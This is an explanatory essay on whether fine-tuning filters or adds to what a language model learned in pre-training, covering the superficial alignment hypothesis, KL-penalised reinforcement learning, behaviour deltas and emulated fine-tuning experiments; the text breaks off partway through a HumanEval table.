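# Does fine-tuning filter what a language model learned in pre-training, or add to it?

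## What does the filtering hypothesis claim?

The filtering hypothesis holds that a large language model's knowledge and skills come from pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly selects among them. A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) to improve its predictions on trillions of words, most of them from the internet. The result is called the base model. Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, is all the later training that turns the base model into a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who wants a better-informed assistant should spend the money on pre-training, because fine-tuning the assistant's behavior will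 not add missing facts.

### From tokens to answers

The pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds around a hundred thousand of them. At each step the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

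Software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Papers mostly use the logarithms of these probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. Because an exponential is never zero, every token and therefore every answer has a probability above zero, which makes one version of the filtering hypothesis untestable.

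Pre-training teaches a model to predict the likely continuation of a text, and the likely continuation of a question may not be its answer. On a quiz sheet, for example, it is the next question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes base models repeating a user's query, producing further questions, adding context, or answering badly. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model puts high probability on his year of birth and on two cities. The fine-tuned version of that model keeps to cities, as the user wanted, but does not have the right one. A large base model has the facts right but does not keep to the question. The example is meant to explain a method and is not evidence by itself, but it illustrates what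 filtering would look like.

Fine-tuning takes several forms. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective and applies it to example prompts paired with the responses the model should give. In learning from human preferences, people compare responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable, often using a second model that predicts their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, and training rewards the attempts that a program can confirm are correct. Many developers now add mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. It continues next-token training on selected data, which often contains a lot of step-by-step reasoning.

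Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' figures for two open models. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion of fine-tuning. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion, 150 billion and 45 billion. In both models, fine-tuning used less than one per cent as many tokens as pre-training. Mid-training used 40 per cent as many in SmolLM3 and under 3 per cent in Olmo 3 7B, so it matters a good deal whether mid-training is counted as pre-training or fine-tuning.

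### Two wordings from 2023

Mitchell and colleagues described an existing intuition that pre-training supplies what a model knows and can do, while fine-tuning "mostly filters this knowledge and skillset". They said nobody had tested this extensively, so they built emulated fine-tuning, a method that combines pre-training at one model size with fine-tuning at another.

A few months earlier, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had stated the idea more precisely and named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for the fine-tuning that makes an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with users. They reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they tested this with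 1,000.

The two wordings are not equivalent. Suppose a base model solves a kind of equation once in fifty attempts, and every time after fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues' wording fits this case, because the base model already had the skill and fine-tuning selected it. The LIMA wording fits less well, because solving equations reliably is hardly a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that nobody defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and that supporters and critics therefore argued past each other for years.

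### Why the prompt spoils the obvious test

Comparing the scores of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same questions can overstate what fine-tuning added. Mitchell and colleagues note that a base model typically needs a careful prompt before it performs a task, while a fine-tuned model typically does not. A base model may fail a question on its own but answer it correctly when the prompt includes a few solved examples. In that case the model already had the skill, and its low score reflects a failure to treat the original prompt as a question to answer.

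The effect can be very large. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varying the text around each question but not the model's weights.

| Text around the question | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Template from DeepSeek-R1, announcing an assistant that thinks before it answers | 0.0% |
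| Qwen's own chat template | 50.6% |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% |
| Nothing | 69.0% |

A researcher who measured this model under the DeepSeek template and then trained it to score 69 per cent could report a gain of 69 points without having taught it any mathematics.

Surprisingly, Qwen does best with the bare question. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in the same study answered more often with a suitable template, as expected. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers, who used question-and-answer data in pre-training, ran questions and answers together as continuous text. If so, Qwen's pre-training already included part of what other developers do in fine-tuning, and "base model" means different things for different model families.

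Researchers have no perfect remedy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses the same prompts for the base models and the models trained by reinforcement learning. That removes one difference but can put the base model at a disadvantage, as the zero in the table shows. Researchers can instead search for the best prompt for each model separately, but many have not searched hard. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had significantly underreported the models' scores before reinforcement learning, compared with official or standardised results. They compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so their check casts doubt on the size of the gains but does not show that there were none.

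### Three claims under one name

Even with the prompt under control, "fine-tuning only filters" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

One is a claim about possibility: fine-tuning makes nothing possible that was impossible before. Taken literally it cannot fail. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that softmax gives some probability to practically any string of tokens, a correct proof of an open conjecture included. The claim gets content only with a budget attached. Li and Liu speak of accessible support, the behaviours a model can produce in practice with finite sampling and search. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses effective support in much the same sense, for solutions frequent enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. The usual yardstick is pass@k,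 the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The possibility claim would be undermined by a set of problems that the base model, well prompted, fails even at the largest practical k, but that the fine-tuned model solves in a few tries. When the answer is a small whole number, thousands of attempts will hit it by chance, so Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful attempts to check whether the reasoning is sound.

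A stronger claim is that fine-tuning only makes existing behaviour more common. A solution that would appear once in 10^30 attempts is possible, but nobody would call it existing behaviour. Much reinforcement learning carries a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the base model. Li and Liu show that in the best attainable model under such a penalty, the log-odds between two responses differ from the base model's by the difference in their rewards divided by β. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than the wrong one becomes more common than it once β drops below about 0.145. Scores can therefore rise sharply even when the base model could already produce every right answer. Some reinforcement learning for reasoning, including that of Liu and colleagues, omits the penalty, so this formula does not apply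 to it.

If fine-tuning only shifts frequencies, Qu expects a large gain at small k and little at large k, where the base model catches up. A gain that persists however large k becomes would count against the claim. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points and presents this as strong evidence that training does more than rerank responses. That conclusion is not justified unless k is very large, because a change in frequency alone can produce a larger gain. If a base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, its pass@256 is about 23 per cent, and raising its success rate to one in ten brings pass@256 to practically 100, a gain of 77 points. A fine-tuned model would be stronger evidence if it carried out a procedure that the base model never produces, even though the base model has all the parts. Qu cites an experiment of this kind by Yuan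 and colleagues, who taught models two functions f and g separately, withheld the combination f(g(x)), and found that reinforcement learning could teach the models to perform it.

The remaining claim is that fine-tuning adds little information compared with pre-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this precise by considering the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the base model's weights. The length includes the program's code and any examples or extra parameters it carries. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A task on which only a very long program gives a good score would be evidence against the claim. Such a task is hard to identify because no procedure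 can compute the shortest program. Experiments give only upper bounds on its length, so finding a short program settles the question for that task, but failing to find one may only mean that it hasn't been discovered yet.

Critics have challenged the information claim with experimental results. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance keeps rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, whereas a purely superficial change should level off early. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates a superficial part of what fine-tuning changes and finds that it is enough for safety and detoxification but leaves a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that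 the question must specify a target score, since the last few points on a task may need far more information than the first sixty. That seems right, but it makes "superficial" a matter of degree, and they decline to set a threshold.

The three claims are distinct. A single new fact takes up very few bits, so fine-tuning could teach the model one, making a new answer available, while adding almost no information. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) treats large gains from training on a single problem as strong evidence that base models already reason well. The result is consistent with the information claim and suggests that the frequency claim is true. The paper is also one of the seven that Chandak and colleagues examined.

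### The rival view

The opposite view is that fine-tuning can build abilities the base model lacked. Reinforcement learning could do this because checking a solution is often easier than writing one, so a program that verifies answers can reward strategies no human demonstrated. Once the model has learned to take one step reliably, its later attempts can build on that step and may reach solutions that were extremely rare at the start of training. Supervised fine-tuning could also add abilities, since its examples can come from a stronger model or an extensive search and contain things the base model would hardly ever produce.

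Li and Liu accept that a model can gain new abilities during fine-tuning, but they attribute these to search, tools, interaction or fresh information, not to reward alone. If the question is only what a model can do after fine-tuning, they concede most of the rival view that fine-tuning adds to what the model learned in pre-training.

The harder, practical objection is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until some attempt succeeds. Qu trained small models on synthetic tasks and found that some performed every component skill reliably but did not improve at all, because no complete solution came up during training. They began to learn after a modest number of supervised examples that combined the skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose pre-training contained only error-free mathematics. Full fine-tuning could teach it to correct errors only by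 running about as long as pre-training, and the paper calls fine-tuning of that length continued pre-training. The two camps may agree on every fact here and differ over where pre-training stops. The paper also accepts that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a base model does.

Qu concludes that the answer depends on what the particular base model can already do. If complete solutions already appear in its samples, reinforcement learning will amplify them. If it has the component skills but rarely or never combines them, training may produce a combination that is new in practice, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks the component skills, Qu expects reinforcement learning to struggle until mid-training or supervised examples have supplied them.

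## How can the two stages be separated after training?

Pre-training and fine-tuning change the same weights, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two stages by inspecting a finished chat model's weights. The model's predictions are easier to divide. For any piece of text, a researcher can compare the chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its own base model and treat the difference as the effect of fine-tuning. Emulated fine-tuning adds this difference to the predictions of a base model of another size. The method needs only the models' output probabilities and no further training. It also avoids part of the prompting problem, because the added difference helps the other base model turn a bare question into an answer.

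### Reward with a penalty for drift

The derivation starts by treating fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. A reward r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x, and training looks for the model p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two models:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = Σ_y p(y|x) · log [ p(y|x) / p_base(y|x) ]

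The sum runs over all possible responses. In practice, one can estimate it by drawing many responses from p and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under p to its probability under the base model. If the base model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). It is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every response. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging the two models can change its value, in this example to 0.51.

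*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the KL penalty is needed because a model that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward. This happens even if the reward reflects human preferences perfectly. Researchers working on translation, summarisation and dialogue had already seen the resulting loss of fluency and variety.

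With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

p*(y|x) = p_base(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the quantity that training maximises gives

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_base) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

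The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best attainable model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and describes the result as long known. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states that the result requires a positive β and a base model that gives every response a probability above zero, which softmax guarantees.

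The solution multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and grows faster when β is small. Korbak and colleagues read the equation as Bayesian inference, in which the base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. In one of their examples, fine-tuning is literally a filter. The only requirement is that the model never produce a curse word, so every text containing one drops to probability zero and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. Sampling from the base model and discarding the texts that contain curse words would give the same distribution.

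### Reading a reward off a finished model

So far the equation leads from a reward to a model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it round. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ p*(y|x) / p_base(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response the reward favours or which model is best. Many rewards differ only in this term, and Rafailov and colleagues pick the one for which Z is 1 and the term disappears. They used the relation to train a model by raising the log-ratio of the response people preferred relative to that of the one they rejected, so they needed no separate model to predict preferences.

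Mitchell and colleagues, all of whom had worked on that paper, applied the relation to models that somebody else had already trained. Given a fine-tuned model and its base model, the log-ratio between them is a reward that the fine-tuned model maximises, whatever procedure produced it. β cancels, and what remains is

log p_tuned(y|x) = log p_base(y|x) + [ log p_tuned(y|x) − log p_base(y|x) ]

The bracketed term is the behaviour delta. Mitchell and colleagues treat the first term as knowledge from pre-training and the delta as what the model gained from fine-tuning.

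### Exchanging the base model

Once the two terms stand apart, they can come from models of different sizes. Let N be the size of the model that supplies the pre-training and M the size of the pair that supplies the behaviour delta:

log p_mixed = log p_base,N + ( log p_tuned,M − log p_base,M ) − log Z

The normaliser has returned, because the two base models are no longer the same and no longer cancel. When N is larger than M, the method is called up-scaling, and when N is smaller, down-scaling. Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has base and chat versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Writing each model's name for its log-probabilities, the two mixtures are:

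- up-scaling: 70B base + (7B chat − 7B base)
- down-scaling: 7B base + (70B chat − 70B base)

Logits would work as well as log-probabilities, because at any one step the two differ by the same constant for every token, and softmax removes that constant.

Up-scaling is useful in practice because fine-tuning a small model is cheap, and several organisations give away large base models that few users could afford to fine-tune. Down-scaling has no practical use, since anyone able to run it already has the large chat model and would do better to use that directly. It is an experiment to show what large-scale fine-tuning achieves without large-scale pre-training.

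*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same formula using logits and points out that its terms can be regrouped. The up-scaled model can also be written as 7B chat + (70B base − 7B base), which is a small chat model adjusted by the difference that extra pre-training scale makes. The sum is identical, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description.

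### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

This simplified example uses invented numbers and allows only three answers to the question about Yo-Yo Ma, each a single token: 1955 (his birth year), Paris (the correct city), and Beijing (a wrong city).

| | 1955 | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned model | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Tuned divided by base | 0.033 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
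| Behaviour delta (logarithm of the ratio) | −3.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Large base model | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Up-scaled model | 0.02 | 0.882 | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning made the small model thirty times less likely to give the year and raised the probabilities of both cities by the same factor. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by these ratios produces the last row. The up-scaled model names Paris in 88 per cent of attempts, whereas the large base model would have given the year more often than not and the small tuned model would have named the wrong city half the time. Because the delta raises both cities equally, Paris remains nine times as likely as Beijing, as in the large base model. Here the delta determines what kind of answer the model gives, a city rather than a year, and the knowledge of which city is correct comes from the large base model.

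The delta can also carry facts. Suppose that fine-tuning had left the small model with 0.02 for the year, 0.78 for Paris and 0.20 for Beijing. The ratios are then 0.033, 3.9 and 1.0, so the delta favours Paris over Beijing by almost four to one. Adding it to a large base model that gives the two cities equal probability (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) raises Paris to 0.78. The large model now gives the right answer because of a fact that came from the small model's fine-tuning. The delta can carry errors too. If the small tuned model favours Beijing by the same margin, adding its delta to the large base model in the table lowers the odds for Paris over Beijing from nine to one to about 2.3 to one.

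### One token at a time

The formula's normaliser, Z, is hard to compute for answers of many tokens because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to the next token. At each step, the software multiplies the large base model's probability for every token by the small pair's ratio for that token, divides by the sum of these products over the vocabulary, draws a token, appends it and repeats.

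This is exact when the sizes match, because the two base probabilities cancel and leave the tuned model's own probabilities, which add up to 1 at every step. When the sizes differ, the products can add up to more or less than 1, and the total changes with the text so far. In the table above, the total is 1 only because both base models give the year the same probability. If the large base model had given the year 0.30, Paris 0.63 and Beijing 0.07, the total would have been about 1.7.

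Dividing by the sum is enough for a one-token answer, but in a longer answer, dividing at every step discards information about where each opening leads. In another invented case, two openings are equally likely, and each can continue in a direct or a rambling way. The small pair's ratio is 1.6 for the direct continuation and 0.4 for the rambling one. After the first opening, the large base model gives the direct continuation a probability of 0.9, and the products of probability and ratio add up to 1.48. After the second, it gives the direct continuation a probability of only 0.1, and the products add up to 0.52. A method that weighed whole answers would choose the first opening 74 per cent of the time. The token-by-token method chooses it only 50 per cent of the time, because the opening is chosen before the continuations enter the calculation.

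Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of approximation "temporally greedy" and connect it with work that interprets preference learning as estimating advantages, meaning how much better one step is than the average step from the same position. In a related approach, *From r to Q* (2024) offers an alternative to the original derivation of direct preference optimization, treating each token as a separate step instead of the whole response as one action. This kind of derivation makes the behaviour delta at a single token meaningful for the pair of models it comes from, but it does not make the mixture exact. How good a token is depends on what follows it, and a large base model continues a text differently from a small one.

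Even if whole answers could be sampled exactly, we still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning would have changed the large model in the way that it changed the small one. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same arithmetic, with an adjustable weight on the small pair's difference, and states that recovering the target model perfectly requires the large model's change to be linear in logit space. Mitchell and colleagues add that difference at full strength everywhere. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, argue that one fixed weight cannot suit every task and every token. They choose a new weight at each step, so that the KL divergence between the mixed model and the large base model is close to the divergence between the small tuned model and its base. Their method assumes instead that fine-tuning moves a large and a small model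 equally far at every token.

### Earlier versions of the arithmetic

Researchers added and subtracted models' predictions before anyone used the technique to separate the stages of training. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned one model on wanted text and another on unwanted text, then added the difference between their logits, multiplied by a weight, to the logits of a base model. Two copies of the smallest GPT-2 model, one trained on harmless comments and the other on toxic ones, were enough to steer a larger GPT-2. The average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations per prompt fell from 0.53 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose weights were private, using only the hundred highest log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned at each step. *DExperts* uses the difference between two fine-tuned models, whereas a behaviour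 delta subtracts the base model's predictions from those of its fine-tuned version and so represents everything that fine-tuning changed.

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared two base models, with no fine-tuned model involved. They subtracted the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's and searched for text with a high difference. They reasoned that small models are more prone to repetition and lack facts that large ones have. They too could not optimise over whole texts, so they scored tokens one at a time. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous, a weakness that up-scaling inherits. After a prompt that should have led to the year 1961, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one, which gave it a higher score than any sensible continuation.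 Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token.

Up-scaling multiplies by the large base model's probability and divides by the small one's, so it can inflate rare tokens in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off the correction for tokens that the small chat model considered improbable. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with the mildest setting but rose to about 0.35 with two stronger ones. The small improvement may well be noise, and they ran their main experiments without this safeguard.

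### Shared vocabularies and running costs

One model's predictions can be subtracted from another's only if both models use the same list of tokens. Models in the same family usually do, but models from different developers often don't. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this restriction by having every model predict the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Their software finds the token sequences that are compatible with the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Since all text is made of the same 256 possible bytes, any two models' predictions can then be compared, and the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model can be used to steer a base model from another family. Generating text this way is slower, because a word takes more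 bytes than tokens.

Up-scaling is slower than ordinary sampling because each new token requires one pass through the large base model and two through small models. For Llama-2, that means using 84 billion weights per token instead of the 70B model's 70 billion. The measured slowdown is larger than this increase of a fifth would suggest. On questions from the Reddit forum ELI5, Mitchell and colleagues obtained 6.1 tokens per second from the up-scaled model and 9.3 from a 70B model on its own. Fan and colleagues found that this kind of arithmetic was 2.4 to 2.8 times slower than a 13B model they had fine-tuned directly, even when the small models had only 1.1 billion weights. They attribute the delay to running several models and passing results between them.

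Speculative decoding recovers much of the lost speed. Normally, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. For up-scaling, the small chat model writes the draft. The small and large base models then each process the whole draft at once, and the software computes the up-scaled model's choice at every position. It keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from that choice, and the small chat model resumes from there. If the first token in the draft differs, the software replaces it with the up-scaled model's choice. The final text is the same as without drafting, but eight-token drafts raised the speed on the ELI5 questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, nearly 2.5 times as fast. Sixteen-token drafts were slightly slower, at 14.2 tokens per second.

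The speed-up depends on the small chat model and the up-scaled model choosing the same token most of the time. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a reply about the calories in a cup of cauliflower. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at most positions but differed greatly at a few, including part of the calorie figure. If fine-tuning filters what a model learned in pre-training, a larger pre-trained model should make a difference there, but this is only one reply.

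### What mixing sizes can prove

Mitchell and colleagues stress that their factorisation applies to any fine-tuned model, however its developers trained it. This is true, but it means the factorisation can't be evidence for the filtering hypothesis. Any tuned model equals its base model times a ratio, just as any number a equals b times a/b when b is not zero. If a developer taught a model a thousand invented facts, the equation would still hold exactly, and all thousand would be in the behaviour delta. It would also hold for a model trained from scratch on entirely different text, as long as the vocabulary was the same. Calling one term knowledge and the other behaviour is a labelling convention. The Bayesian reading has the same limitation, since a suitable reward can update a prior that gives every text some probability into almost any distribution.

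There is a testable prediction only when the two sizes differ. If fine-tuning selects among what pre-training supplied, and does so in much the same way at both sizes, then an up-scaled model should have the large model's facts and a down-scaled model should lack them. Suppose that the large model in the invented example, once fine-tuned, did give 0.02, 0.882 and 0.098, as up-scaling predicted. Its delta then favours both cities equally. Adding that delta to the small base model gives 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, so the down-scaled model gives the right kind of answer but is equally likely to name either city. If fine-tuning had instead taught the large model that Ma was born in Paris, the fact would have been in the delta, and the down-scaled model would have named Paris too. In the actual experiments, larger pre-training mostly improved factuality and larger fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness,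 broadly as the hypothesis predicts.

Even so, these comparisons measure the effect of scale, and they can miss facts that fine-tuning adds at every size. An up-scaled model and the small chat model contain the same behaviour delta, so any fact in it helps both, and its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference measures the benefit of larger pre-training, which can be large even if fine-tuning also added facts.

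Down-scaling comes closer to testing the hypothesis. The down-scaled model and the small chat model share a base model and differ only in whether the delta comes from large or small models. If the large delta made answers much more factual, that would count against pure filtering. If it made little difference, the explanation could be filtering, or it could be that fine-tuning taught the large and small models about the same number of facts, perhaps because both learned from the same examples.

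Poor results from a mixed model are even harder to interpret. Knowledge and behaviour may not separate as the hypothesis supposes, or they may separate well enough while the token-by-token approximation degrades the results. A large chat model fine-tuned in the ordinary way provides a partial check, since it shows how far the up-scaled model falls short of the model it is meant to emulate, but not which of the two causes is responsible.

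## What did scaling each stage alone change?

Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on average, larger pre-training mostly reduced factual errors and larger fine-tuning mostly made answers more satisfying, but there were exceptions. In one of the three model families, the down-scaled answers contained far more errors than the small chat model's.

### Four systems, 512 prompts

Mitchell and colleagues used open models that are now several generations old. The Llama-2 models had 7 and 70 billion weights, and the Falcon models had 7 and 180 billion. For the first Llama family, they used base models with 7 and 65 billion weights and, as the fine-tuned version, Vicuna, which is Llama fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. Falcon's chat models also learned from shared conversations, through supervised fine-tuning alone. Llama-2's chat models had reinforcement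 learning from human preferences as well.

The small chat model, the large chat model, the up-scaled model and the down-scaled model all answered the same 512 prompts. Half were everyday requests, such as film recommendations or help with home maintenance, from Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues for training helpful and harmless assistants. The other half were harder factual questions about science, history and politics from the Reddit forum ELI5, none longer than 30 words.

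GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored the answers. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied with the answer. For factuality, it counted the answer's inaccuracies. It had to give its reasons before either number.

Mitchell and colleagues then placed each mixed model on a scale between the two ordinary chat models:

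normalised score = (mixed − small) / (large − small)

Each term is one system's average rating. A score of 0 means the mixed model did as well as the small chat model, 1 means it did as well as the large one, and a negative score means it did worse than the small one. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. If the small chat model made 0.8 errors per answer, the large one 0.5 and a mixed model 0.6, the mixed model would score 0.67.

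| Prompts and models | Helpfulness, up-scaled | Helpfulness, down-scaled | Factuality, up-scaled | Factuality, down-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, Llama-1 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Anthropic-HH, Llama-2 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Anthropic-HH, Falcon | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −2.39 |
| ELI5, Llama-1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| ELI5, Llama-2 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
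| ELI5, Falcon | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.58 | −1.53 |
| Published average | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

On average, replacing the small base model with a large one produced 67 per cent of the factuality gain but only 30 per cent of the helpfulness gain. Replacing the small pair's behaviour delta with a large pair's produced 73 per cent of the helpfulness gain. The larger delta improved helpfulness more than the larger base model did in all six comparisons.

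The larger base model did more for factuality in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Llama-1 on ELI5, where the larger delta brought 79 per cent of the gain and the larger base model 43 per cent. In this family, the largest Vicuna had 33 billion weights, while the large base model had 65 billion. This mismatch should have favoured the up-scaled model, which had a bigger base than the chat model that defined a score of 1, so it doesn't explain why up-scaling came out behind. It may also have distorted the down-scaled result, in a way that is harder to predict. Mitchell and colleagues list only 7B and 65B base models for this family, so they appear to have subtracted the predictions of a 65B base model from those of a 33B chat model. That would mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of a smaller network.

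The published average for down-scaled factuality, 0.31, is misleading because the six values in the column average −0.35. They give 0.31 only if the two Falcon values are counted as zero, which Mitchell and colleagues do not mention doing. Without Falcon, the averages are 0.72 for up-scaling and 0.46 for down-scaling, which still favours pre-training but by a smaller margin.

Falcon's negative scores may come from rounding. The 180B chat and base models did not fit into memory together, so for down-scaling Mitchell and colleagues stored the models' weights with 8 bits each instead of 16, which they acknowledge probably affected the quality of the text. Rounding errors in the two models' predictions may not cancel in the delta. A large negative score could also arise if Falcon's small and large chat models made almost the same number of errors, because the formula would then divide by a number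 close to zero.

### Do the gains add up?

The scores of the two mixed models should sum to 1 if the effect of scaling each stage doesn't depend on the size of the other. Suppose larger pre-training always adds P points to a rating and larger fine-tuning always adds F points. The large chat model then beats the small one by P + F points, the up-scaled model scores P/(P + F), and the down-scaled model scores F/(P + F). If the two scores don't sum to 1, then the effect of one stage depends on the size of the other, or the method has introduced errors.

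For helpfulness, the sums range from 0.92 to 1.22 and average 1.03, so the gains roughly add up. This is mildly reassuring about the method, although a real interaction and an approximation error could cancel each other. For factuality, the sums are 1.08, 1.44, 1.22 and 0.98 for the Llama models, and −1.81 and −0.95 for Falcon, where the gains clearly don't add up. The Llama sums tend to exceed 1, which suggests that a larger base model and a larger delta each supply some of the same improvement.

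Such an overlap can arise even when fine-tuning teaches no facts. In the invented example about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, with his year of birth left out, the large base model gives Paris nine times the probability of Beijing, and the small base model gives them equal probability. If fine-tuning only shifts probability towards a model's most likely answer, by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, the large model then gives Paris 81 times the probability of Beijing, while the small model still gives the cities equal probability.

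The large pair's delta therefore multiplies the odds of Paris by nine. Adding it to the small base model gives the down-scaled model, which names Paris 90 per cent of the time. The up-scaled model does too, because its large base model already names Paris that often and the small delta changes nothing. The small chat model is right 50 per cent of the time and the large one 98.8 per cent, so each mixed model scores 0.82 and the two scores sum to 1.64.

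In this example, the large delta contains knowledge from large-scale pre-training. Down-scaling can therefore make answers more factual even if the filtering hypothesis is entirely correct. The gains of 31 to 79 per cent in the Llama families neither show that fine-tuning added facts nor rule it out, because the experiment measures how much each delta contributes, not where the delta's knowledge came from.

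Chance also accounts for some of the spread. In a chart of Llama-2's results on ELI5, all the systems average about 0.5 to 0.9 errors per answer and score 75 to 82 points for helpfulness, so the 7B and 70B chat models differ by at most 0.4 errors and 7 points. If errors occur independently, an average of 0.7 errors over 256 answers has a standard error of about 0.05. That is at least 0.15 on the normalised scale, or less if the systems tend to make errors on the same prompts. The table's difference between 0.58 and 0.64 is therefore meaningless, and even 0.34 against 0.64 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for the general pattern is that it recurs across model families and prompts.

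### More weight for the larger base model

In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues rewrote up-scaling as the small chat model's predictions plus the difference between the two base models' predictions, and multiplied this difference by 1.2 or 1.5. On ELI5, the added weight removed nearly all of the remaining gap in factual errors between the up-scaled Llama-2 model and the 70B chat model. Helpfulness fell somewhat but stayed above that of the 7B chat model. It seems that giving more weight to a large base model's predictions can improve accuracy while weakening the behaviour that users like.

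They also tested the weights on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Automated tests check whether each program is correct, so these results do not depend on GPT-4's judgement.

| System | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 7B chat | 12.8% |
| 70B base | 20.7% |
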